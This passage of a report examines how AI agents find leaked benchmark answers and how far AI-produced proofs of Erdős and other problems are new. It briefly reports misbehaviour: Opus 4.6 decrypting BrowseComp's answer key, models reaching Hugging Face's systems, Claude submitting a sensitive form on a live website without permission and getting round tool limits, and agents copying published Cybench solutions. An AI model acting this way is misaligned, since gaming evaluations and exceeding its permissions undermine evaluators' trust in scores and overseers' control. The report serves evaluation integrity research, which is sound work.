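The transcripts also contain strong evidence that the agent used what it found. On MedMCQA, its provisional answer was right 19% of the time just before it retrieved a leaked answer and 79% of the time one turn later. The team counted turns with no provisional answer as wrong, which somewhat exaggerates the increase. But both figures are for the same questions, so differences in difficulty can't explain the increase.

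### Were the leaked questions equally hard?

Wang and colleagues estimate how much leaks raise the total score by comparing questions with a leak to questions without one. This assumes that the two groups are equally hard, but their own figures for MedMCQA are a reason to doubt that.

| Most serious leak found | Questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 533 | 90.2% |
| Suspicious address only | 934 | 84.4% |
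| Question without the answer | 115 | 61.7% |
| Question with the answer | 507 | 94.9% |

The agent scored 28 points lower when it found the question without the answer than when it found no leak. This is probably because it searched for longer on hard questions, which gave it more chances to find copies of them. Seeing the question again is unlikely to have lowered the score that much.

The size of the estimate depends heavily on how the agent would have done on the 507 questions without the leaks. If x is its accuracy in that case, in per cent, the leaks raised the total score by:

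(507/2,089) × (94.9 − x)

If those questions were as easy as the ones with no leak, the agent would have scored 90.2 on them without the leaks, and the leaks added about 1 point to its overall score. If they were as hard as the ones where the agent found only the question, it would have scored 61.7, and the leaks added about 8 points overall. The table doesn't show which estimate is closer. The team could narrow the range by blocking the leaked pages and running the 507 questions again, as Scale AI did with its flagged questions.

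The same problem affects the team's headline figure that leakage inflated scores by up to 4%. The figure is for the medical part of Humanity's Last Exam and matches the gap between the agent's score on all 149 questions (24.8%) and its score on the 77 with no sign of leakage (20.8%). But the agent retrieved answers to only three of the questions. It got all three right, so those leaks added at most 3/149, or 2 points, even if it would have failed all three without them. The rest of the gap comes mostly from questions where the only sign of leakage was a suspicious address, and those questions may have been easier. The judge may also have missed some leaked answers, so the true effect could be larger than 2 points.

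A test can also leak many answers with little effect on the score. Wang and colleagues gave Google's Gemini Deep Research the first 100 MedQA questions and found that, for 60 of them, it had visited pages containing both the question and the answer. It scored 99% with search and 97% without. If it would have given the same answers again without search, at most three of its 99 correct answers depended on what it found. It may have memorised many of the others rather than worked them out, because MedQA has been public for years.

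### Solutions to hacking and programming tasks

CAISI searched its old test logs for agents that had found solutions to hacking and programming tasks. It used a language model to read the transcripts, and people confirmed every success it counted.

Cybench's hacking challenges come from past competitions, and contestants have often posted their solutions. Across its 40 challenges, CAISI found three instances in which GPT-5 succeeded by using a published solution, one in which o3 did, and none for the other models it reviewed. These counts can't be read as rates, because CAISI had run some models more often than others. GPT-5 and o3 were among the newer and more capable models, as one would expect, since more capable agents are also better at finding material they shouldn't use.

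On SWE-bench Verified, every model had one attempt at each of 498 tasks. In two of them, o3 read a newer version of the code and used it in its solution. CAISI found no such case for GPT-5, Claude Opus 4, o4-mini or DeepSeek's R1-0528. Opus 4 looked at some later changes to the projects, but never at the fix for the problem it was working on.

Two tasks out of 498 are worth 0.4 points, so looking up later code probably had little effect on these scores. Memorised fixes may be a bigger problem on this benchmark, since OpenAI's audit got models to recite so much of its content. CAISI also warned that its search may have missed cases. It found failed attempts to solve tasks in unintended ways much more often than successful ones. For example, agents tried to guess a Cybench solution from the wording of the challenge but never guessed correctly.

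### Using an answer without needing it

Rerunning a test with a page blocked can show what an agent would have done without that page, which a transcript can't. In March 2026, Anthropic corrected Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp scores after improving its program for detecting leaked answers. The highest score came from a multi-agent setup, in which one copy of the model divides up the work and others search. The new program flagged 11 of that run's 1,266 problems as ones where the agents had reached the answer in an unintended way.

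Anthropic blocked the leaks it had found and ran the 11 problems again. The agents still answered eight correctly, so the total number of correct answers fell from 1,099 to 1,096 and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

On those eight problems, the agents had used a leaked answer but apparently didn't depend on it. The rerun doesn't prove that they solved all eight properly, since they may have remembered an answer or found another copy that nobody had blocked.

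The other three problems are weak evidence that the agents depended on the leaked pages, because an agent can fail on a second attempt by bad luck. If the agents had an 86.6% chance of solving each problem, they would miss three or more out of 11 about 17% of the time. Rerunning each problem several times, with and without the leaked pages, would show more clearly whether the pages had made the difference.

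Anthropic found a different pattern with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model. Its multi-agent run also had 11 flagged problems, but it solved only five of them after the company blocked the leaks. The score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%, which implies seven fewer right answers, although the rerun accounts for only six. Bad luck is an unlikely explanation, because a model with an 82% chance of solving each problem would miss six or more out of 11 less than 1% of the time. Sonnet may have relied more on the leaks, or the flagged problems may have been harder than average for it.

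An evaluator can also mark every flagged answer wrong without rerunning the problems. That would have given Opus 4.6 a multi-agent score of 85.94%, which is too low if the agents could have solved some of the 11 problems anyway. Anthropic used this method on three newly flagged answers in its best single-agent run, and the score fell from 83.97% to 83.73%. The choice between the two methods matters little with so few cases, but on MedMCQA, marking all the leaked answers wrong would remove about 23 points.

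In two cases, Opus 4.6 recognised that it was taking BrowseComp and obtained the answers. OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026) lists this behaviour as an AI incident. In July 2026, OpenAI models reached Hugging Face's own systems while looking for solutions to a benchmark. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) covers this episode among others.

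### Blocklists, markers and encryption

A blocklist stops an agent's tools from returning pages from certain sites. It works well against known copies of the answers, but someone has to find each copy first, and new ones keep appearing. Blocking a whole site also hides its legitimate pages. For example, an agent that needs the documentation for AI software may not be able to do its task without Hugging Face.

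The opposite approach is to allow only approved sources, but this can fail if the test came from one of them. Valyu, a research agent that appears to search curated collections, retrieved no leaked answers on the 100 MedQA questions. On PubMedQA, which takes its questions from abstracts in a medical database, Wang and colleagues found leakage on 78% of questions. Part of that figure depends on how leakage is defined, because PubMedQA normally gives the test-taker the abstract to read.

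Canary strings are markers that help developers keep tests out of training data. During a search, a program could also use them to discard any page that contains one before the agent sees it. But this works only if every copy of the test still has the string. Han and colleagues found copies of Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA without it, and in some cases the people who uploaded them had removed it.

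Those two tests also require users to request access on Hugging Face. This keeps out casual visitors and search engines, but anyone with access can upload the file again without the restriction. The copies that the Scale AI team found had been uploaded this way. The team asked for several of them to be removed or restricted, so anyone who repeats the study might find fewer leaks.

An agent is unlikely to come across encrypted answers by accident, because an ordinary search for the question won't match the encrypted text. Encryption also keeps readable answers out of training data. But researchers have to be able to decrypt a public benchmark to use it, so a capable agent may be able to decrypt it too. Encryption also doesn't help if someone has posted a readable copy elsewhere.

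Outsiders need transcripts to check for contamination, but publishing them can create new leaks, because a full transcript may contain the question, the answer and the page where the agent found it. Han and colleagues warned of this but still released their complete logs so that others could check the results. An evaluator could instead publish summaries and give the full transcripts only to auditors, though outsiders would then have to trust the auditors.

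### Checking the search results as well

Since each of these measures misses something, evaluators can also review the transcripts. Anthropic did this when it tested Opus 4.6 on Humanity's Last Exam, much as it did later for the September 2026 system card. The blocklist covered the search tool and the tool that opens pages. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the transcripts, and people checked the ones it flagged.

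Even this combination missed some leaks. Later in February 2026, an improved detection program found three more, and Anthropic lowered the model's score from 53.1% to 53.0%. The correction is tiny, but it shows why developers should explain how they reviewed the transcripts when they publish a score. If a developer reports no leaks, readers need to know whether it checked only the addresses or also had a model read the pages.

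The main obstacle for outsiders is that companies don't usually release full transcripts from their research agents. With Gemini Deep Research, Wang and colleagues could see the final answer, a summary and a list of visited pages, but not the agent's searches or reasoning. They could establish exposure by matching the pages against the questions and checking the results by hand, but they had much less evidence about whether the agent had used those pages.

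### Taking the web away

An offline copy of the web prevents more leaks than any filter, provided that the agent can't reach anything else. The copy still includes any leaked answers that were online when it was saved, so reviewers have to search it for them, but they can do this once, before the test, instead of checking new pages after every run. Wang and colleagues recommend that all agents search the same isolated collection, so that differences in their scores come from the agents and not from the pages available that day. However, the experiments with BrowseComp-Plus showed that results on saved pages don't always carry over to the live web.

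Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described things Claude had done on real websites without permission, such as submitting a sensitive form. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, reports that the company then switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that new monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. These actions were the main reason for the change, made in October 2026, rather than models finding answers during tests.

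The decision also protects scores, because an agent without live access can't retrieve an answer that someone posted yesterday. In some of the incidents, Claude had got around limits on its tool for opening pages, which is a further reason to doubt blocklists. According to Rijo, the new monitoring blocked every case that Anthropic had described, but this is a weak test of how it will handle new ones, because Anthropic already knew about those cases. In the meantime, Anthropic can run coding tests offline fairly easily, but a test of how well an agent searches today's web has to use saved pages or wait.

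## Open mathematical problems as evidence

Some evaluators block websites or filter training data to keep answers away from a model. They don't need to do this with an unsolved problem, because nobody has written down an answer. If a model proves a conjecture that nobody has proved before, it can't have recalled the proof or found it online, even if it trained on every mathematics paper and could search the web while working on it.

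The argument depends on the problem being unsolved, which is hard to establish because the solution may be in an obscure paper that never mentions the problem. Even if the problem is unsolved, someone may have solved a close variant, so that the model has to change only a few steps. The people working with the model may also supply the key idea. Mathematicians have met all three difficulties since October 2025, mostly with problems posed by Paul Erdős.

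### What "open" means on the Erdős site

Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed thousands of questions in papers and letters and offered cash prizes for some of them. The mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting them on a website in 2023, and AI companies came to treat the site as a benchmark (Quanta Magazine, *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, 2026). The site marks each problem as open or solved. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) says that "open" has meant roughly that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a solution and didn't find one.

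In October 2025, Mehtaab Sawhney of Columbia University came across Problem 339 on the site and thought it looked too easy to still be open. He asked ChatGPT, which pointed him to a published solution. He and Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, then used it to find solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another 11, as Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* recounts. An OpenAI executive posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved problems. Bloom objected that the model had found papers he didn't know about, and the executive withdrew the post.

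Finding those papers was useful work that people had failed to do. It was evidence that GPT-5 could search well, but it left open whether GPT-5 could have solved any of the ten problems itself. The site's totals don't separate solutions that AI tools found in the literature from solutions they worked out. By February 2026, AI tools had helped move about 100 problems to the solved list, mostly through literature search.

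### What 700 attempts produced

Feng and colleagues, a team led by Google DeepMind, made the distinction explicit. In December 2025 they ran Aletheia, a research agent built on the company's Gemini model, on all 700 problems then listed as open. The agent checked its own work and put forward 212 answers as possibly correct. Human mathematicians could grade 200 of them as right or wrong, and found 137 of those fundamentally flawed.

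The other 63 were technically correct, but 50 of them answered a question Erdős hadn't meant to ask. Usually a technical term had more than one accepted meaning and Aletheia had picked the wrong one. In some cases the site, or Erdős, had misstated the problem and made it far too easy. That left 13 meaningful answers, which the team sorted into four classes.

| Class | What happened | Count | Example |
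|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous resolution | Aletheia found the first known solution | 2 | Problem 1051 |
| Partial AI solution | It found the first known solution to one part | 3 | Problem 654 |
| Independent rediscovery | It found a solution, and people later found an earlier one in print | 3 | Problem 1089 |
| Literature identification | It found that someone had already published a solution | 5 | Problem 333 |

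Problem 1051 is about sequences that grow very fast, such as 4, 16, 256, 65,536, in which each number is the square of the last. Multiplying each number by the next, taking the reciprocals and adding them up gives 1/(4 × 16) + 1/(16 × 256) and so on. Erdős asked whether the total is always irrational, meaning that no fraction p/q equals it. Aletheia proved that it is. If the total were p/q, then multiplying the part of the sum from the nth term onwards by q and by the first n numbers in the sequence would give a positive whole number, because the multiplication clears all the denominators. But the remaining terms shrink so quickly that the result eventually falls below 1, which is a contradiction.

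The proof uses a classical idea, though the team could not trace it to any particular human argument. They describe the problem as "slightly non-trivial". The other autonomous resolution, Problem 652, followed immediately from published theorems.

In Problem 654, Erdős asked whether, among n points in the plane with no four on a circle, at least one point must have nearly n different distances to the others. Aletheia showed that the answer is no by putting half the points on the horizontal axis and half on the vertical axis, in mirror-image pairs. A point on one axis is equally far from both members of a pair on the other, so it can have at most about three quarters of n different distances. Erdős had also asked a version in which no three points lie on a line, which Aletheia got wrong, so the team counted the solution as partial.

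For Problem 1089, the team found that two mathematicians had answered the question in a passing remark in 1981, apparently without knowing that Erdős had asked it. The agent's reasoning log mentioned the sequel to their paper many times, but showed that the agent never opened the paper itself. Feng and colleagues considered this a very likely case of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces training data without attribution. The log is good evidence that Aletheia didn't look the answer up, but it can't show whether the model remembered it. Problem 397 raises the same doubt. Its solution was essentially the same as that of a 2012 question used to select China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad, and developers have good reason to train on olympiad questions.

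Aletheia cited a 1977 paper in which Erdős and Donald Newman had settled Problem 333. A few weeks later, two hobbyists, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, got a solution from GPT-5.2. On Christmas morning, Barreto announced Problem 333 as probably the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved on its own. Within hours, another user of the site pointed out the 1977 paper.

The team first counted nine new solutions, full or partial. After searching the literature and consulting outside experts, it was left with five, or 0.7% of the 700 problems. By August 2026, Quanta Magazine was crediting the project with four new solutions and nine old ones, so one more had probably turned out to be known. The team spent longer checking whether solutions were new than checking the proofs. It also suspected that people had long ago worked out the remaining solutions and thought them too minor to publish.

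### How much was already in print

At the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Terence Tao listed several things that announcements of AI proofs often leave out, including "the degree of contamination of the problem with prior literature" (Tao 2026, *Mathematics in the age of AI*). Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, describe the two ends of such a scale of contamination. At one end, the full solution is in print and the model reproduces it. Towards the other, the model combines known results in a way that would count as research if a person did it. This is close to the scale from recall to derivation, but it measures what the literature contained, not what the model did with it.

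Problem 728 is an intermediate case. Barreto and Price got a solution from GPT-5.2 Pro in early January 2026, and this time nobody could find an earlier one. Tao called it a milestone and said the problem was solved "more or less autonomously", but added that people had found similar results with similar proofs. The number theorist Carl Pomerance then wrote a short note showing that the methods of one of his earlier papers also solved the problem. The model therefore had no known solution to Problem 728 to copy, but it may have adapted one to a neighbouring problem.

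Problem 281 is harder to classify. Tao called GPT-5.2 Pro's solution "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of AI solving an open problem, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*. An earlier solution then turned up in the literature, but Tao judged the model's proof "rather different" from the earlier ones, so it was probably not a copy. An evaluator who checked only for a published solution would have dismissed a result that the model may well have worked out.

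By the middle of January there were enough cases for Tao to see a pattern. He arranged them in four steps:

1. AI working alone produced short solutions by standard techniques, and people often found a very similar result already in print.
2. AI modified an existing solution, for example by extending a partial one to the whole problem.
3. People and AI worked together closely on moderately complicated new solutions, with AI supplying key calculations or steps.
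4. People solved difficult problems by mostly traditional means, and AI helped with secondary tasks such as code and references.

Solutions tended to be easier or less original the more the AI did by itself. The Decoder reports that Tao attributed this partly to selection, because people can run an autonomous system on hundreds of neglected problems, some of which are easy.

The third step is the hardest for outsiders to assess, because a published proof doesn't show who thought of what. Ideas can also reach a model indirectly. GPT-5.2 Pro's solution to Problem 205 resembled an informal argument that Wouter van Doorn, a regular contributor to Bloom's site, had posted in the comments under the problem. Help that contains no mathematics matters less. For example, Barreto and Price found that GPT-5.2 made little progress if they told it that a problem was unsolved, so they learned to present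 problems as easier than they were, which may have kept the model working.

The pattern began to weaken in the spring, when Price gave GPT-5.4 Pro a single prompt about Problem 1196, which concerns sets such as {2, 5, 9, 21}, where no number divides another. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* reports that the model seems to have used a method totally new for problems of this kind. Mathematicians who had tried the problem began by restating it in terms of probability. The model didn't, but Tao told Nature that its solution implied a link between numbers and probability. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, who had been unimpressed by earlier AI solutions to Erdős problems, called the result "reasonably interesting".

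### First Proof

Researchers constantly solve small problems on the way to larger results, and for a while the proofs exist only in their notes. In February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues published ten such questions, from nine areas of mathematics, in *First Proof*. They had answered each one in about five pages and had never posted the answers or presented them in a talk. They encrypted their answers and released them about a week later. In the meantime, anyone could try the questions with any AI system, including ones that could search the web.

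Each First Proof question had a short answer that a person had already found, so these were not open problems in the usual sense. That is an advantage in a test, because a model that fails on an open problem may have been attempting something impossible.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said in Scientific American's *Mathematicians issue a major challenge to AI* that the problems "cannot be found in any LLM's training data". This was too optimistic for one of them, contributed by Martin Hairer, who won a Fields Medal in 2014. Hairer had asked whether shifting a random field from quantum physics by a smooth function changes which events have probability zero. He had once posted a very short sketch of the proof on his homepage, and overlooked it when he chose the question. The Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, still had a copy.

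GPT-5.2 Pro either found the note or remembered it. Its answer quoted the note and described it as containing a detailed proof, but the note had only a rough sketch. Hairer rejected the answer because mathematicians don't accept a result based on a rough sketch. The quotation is clear evidence that the model used the note. A more careful model could have taken the conclusion and outline from the note, filled in the details without mentioning it, and appeared to have solved the problem without help.

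Something like this may have happened with the tenth question, on a method for speeding up a large calculation. The contributor, Tamara Kolda, judged the best AI answer to be better than her own. She then searched for its main idea and found it in an existing paper that the answer hadn't cited.

According to the Harvard Mathematics Department, it was hard to tell in some of the public's attempts how much the AI had done and how much mathematicians had guided it. The organisers therefore ran the tests themselves for a second set of ten problems. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that contributors first tried their candidate problems on several models, under agreements that the companies would not keep the data. Two problems were dropped because a result in the literature gave the answer almost at once. The organisers then ran four systems without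 human help, and about 30 experts refereed the solutions without knowing which system had written them.

For seven of the ten problems, the referees rated at least one solution as flawless or in need of only minor revisions. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the best system got six or seven problems basically right. For one problem, on equations with random noise, a system impressed the referees with a correct proof that took a different approach from the contributor's. No system made real progress on the problem in metric geometry.

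The systems did best where the literature contained something similar. Three of them solved a geometry problem by translating the proof of a related problem that the contributor, Richard Schwartz, had already published. Several of the solutions followed Schwartz's earlier paper line by line, down to the labels B, T, D and H, without citing it. The new proof was not in that paper, so the systems had adapted a published proof rather than recalled one. The copied labels make the adaptation unusually easy to see.

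### Sixty-eight conjectures chosen in advance

Tao also complained that people announce successes but not failures. Suppose one company tries 1,000 problems and solves ten, and another tries 20 and also solves ten. If both announce only their solutions, readers see ten solutions from each, although one system succeeded 1% of the time and the other 50%. In early 2026, a volunteer database of attempts at Erdős problems showed a success rate of 1% to 2%, much lower than the announcements alone suggested.

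*FrontierMath Erdős* was a direct response. In August 2026, Bloom chose the 68 conjectures he considered most interesting and difficult from the 652 problems then open on the site. He required that a human solution to any of them would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Most had received a great deal of attention over the decades, so a forgotten solution is much less likely than for the 700 problems Aletheia tried. Bloom and Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI, a research group, then gave every model the same conjectures under the same rules and reported every result.

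Each model gets one attempt at each conjecture, with up to $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. It works without help or internet access, but it can consult a saved collection of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier. It has to prove the conjecture true or false in Lean, a formal language in which a program can check every step. The checker rejects the kind of vague passages that First Proof's referees complained about. But a model might find a correct argument and run out of money while translating it into Lean.

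A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68 conjectures. The other four models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, settled none. Astra's success rate was 2.9%, with a margin of error from about 0.4% to 10%. The run cost about $20,000, or roughly $10,000 for each conjecture settled.

Astra also disproved a third conjecture in that run, Erdős's Problem 1, which dates from 1931. Adamczewski and Bloom didn't count it towards the score because it cost $405. The problem is to find how small the largest member can be in a set of n whole numbers whose subsets all have different sums. Doubling from 1, as in {1, 2, 4, 8}, gives a largest member of half of 2ⁿ, but some sets, such as {3, 5, 6, 7}, have a slightly smaller one. Erdős conjectured that the largest member could never fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra proved that it can fall below any fixed fraction if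 the set is large enough.

Adamczewski and Bloom reported separately on further attempts with larger budgets. Across all its attempts, Astra settled five of the 68 conjectures, at a cost of more than $220,000. It settled the original two every time it tried, ten times in all, so those successes were not luck. On a first reading, the six disproofs of one conjecture used three distinct arguments, and the four proofs of the other also used three. A model reciting one memorised proof would be unlikely to vary it so much.

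All the scores so far come from models that could not have trained on a solution. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a web page that tracks the benchmark, lists every conjecture since solved, with or without AI. By October 29, 2026, it listed 17, many of them solved in a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. The latest training cutoff among the models tested was June 2026, before any of these solutions appeared. For newer models, Epoch AI can leave out the conjectures solved before their training cutoffs and compare models on the rest.

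Because Bloom fixed the list of 68 conjectures in August, it is also useful for judging results from outside the benchmark. A company that chooses which of its proofs to publish still can't choose which conjectures readers will count. A quarter of them had solutions within about three months. This is much better evidence than a list of successes with no total, although it doesn't give a success rate for any one model, because outsiders don't know how many attempts or how much money went into the solutions.

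### Three famous conjectures

In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, a question known as the unit distance problem. Four points at the corners of a square with unit sides give four such pairs, and four points forming two unit equilateral triangles that share a side give five. Erdős conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than n. On May 20, 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved this by constructing sets of points with more such pairs than the conjecture allowed.

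In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture and a Lean version of it. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, finding an answer even slightly better than the standard approximation is as hard as the hardest problems in a large class called NP. In November, researchers used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. It concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers.

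These solutions were not copied. Specialists had worked on all three problems for decades and had published many partial results, so they would have known of a complete solution. For the Riemann hypothesis, the training data would have contained plenty of wrong answers to copy, since mathematicians regularly receive supposed proofs. Most experts believed the unit distance conjecture was true, so a model that repeated prevailing opinion would have tried to prove it.

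The case against recall is therefore much stronger than for Problem 1051, where an unread paper might still contain the proof. But people may have steered the models, and Adamczewski and Bloom point out that we can't tell how much, because the prompts and interactions behind the mid-2026 announcements were not public. This doubt doesn't apply to the conjectures Astra settled in Epoch AI's tests, where the model worked alone.

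It is harder to tell how much of each solution came from known parts. The unit distance construction uses established tools from algebraic number theory, a distant field that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. The combination was new enough that Tim Gowers, a Fields medallist, wrote that he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, "without any hesitation". Other mathematicians, including Bloom, soon used related techniques to disprove a version of another old conjecture, which also suggests that the approach was new to them. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, said that the proof uses a completely new construction, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog post *The Mathocalypse*.

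Using known results doesn't make a proof less of an achievement, because human mathematicians also build on published theorems. In the unit distance case, the model at least transferred methods to a problem whose solution it had never seen. But Adamczewski and Bloom warn that even a famous problem may need only a small, overlooked change to existing methods, and that experts can take a long time to tell a new idea from a repackaged one.

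The mathematician Peter Sarnak has proposed a more direct test, which *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes. In his "AlphaZero Test", a theorem prover would receive only the elementary statement of the Ramanujan conjecture, which mathematicians proved in the 1970s using a great deal of advanced theory. The prover would get no outside data or theory, so it would have to develop whatever it needed. Success would be evidence that it can derive a proof from something close to first principles, but a failed attempt would reveal little about its value in research, because nobody expects mathematicians to work without the literature.

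The famous proofs also can't show how often a model succeeds. Someone trying to settle a particular conjecture needs to know the chance of success on it. In the one test that reported every failure, the success rate was still low for hard problems chosen in advance. After the benchmark run, Adamczewski and Bloom kept running Astra on the conjectures it hadn't settled. It completed 172 attempts on 56 of them and produced no proofs.
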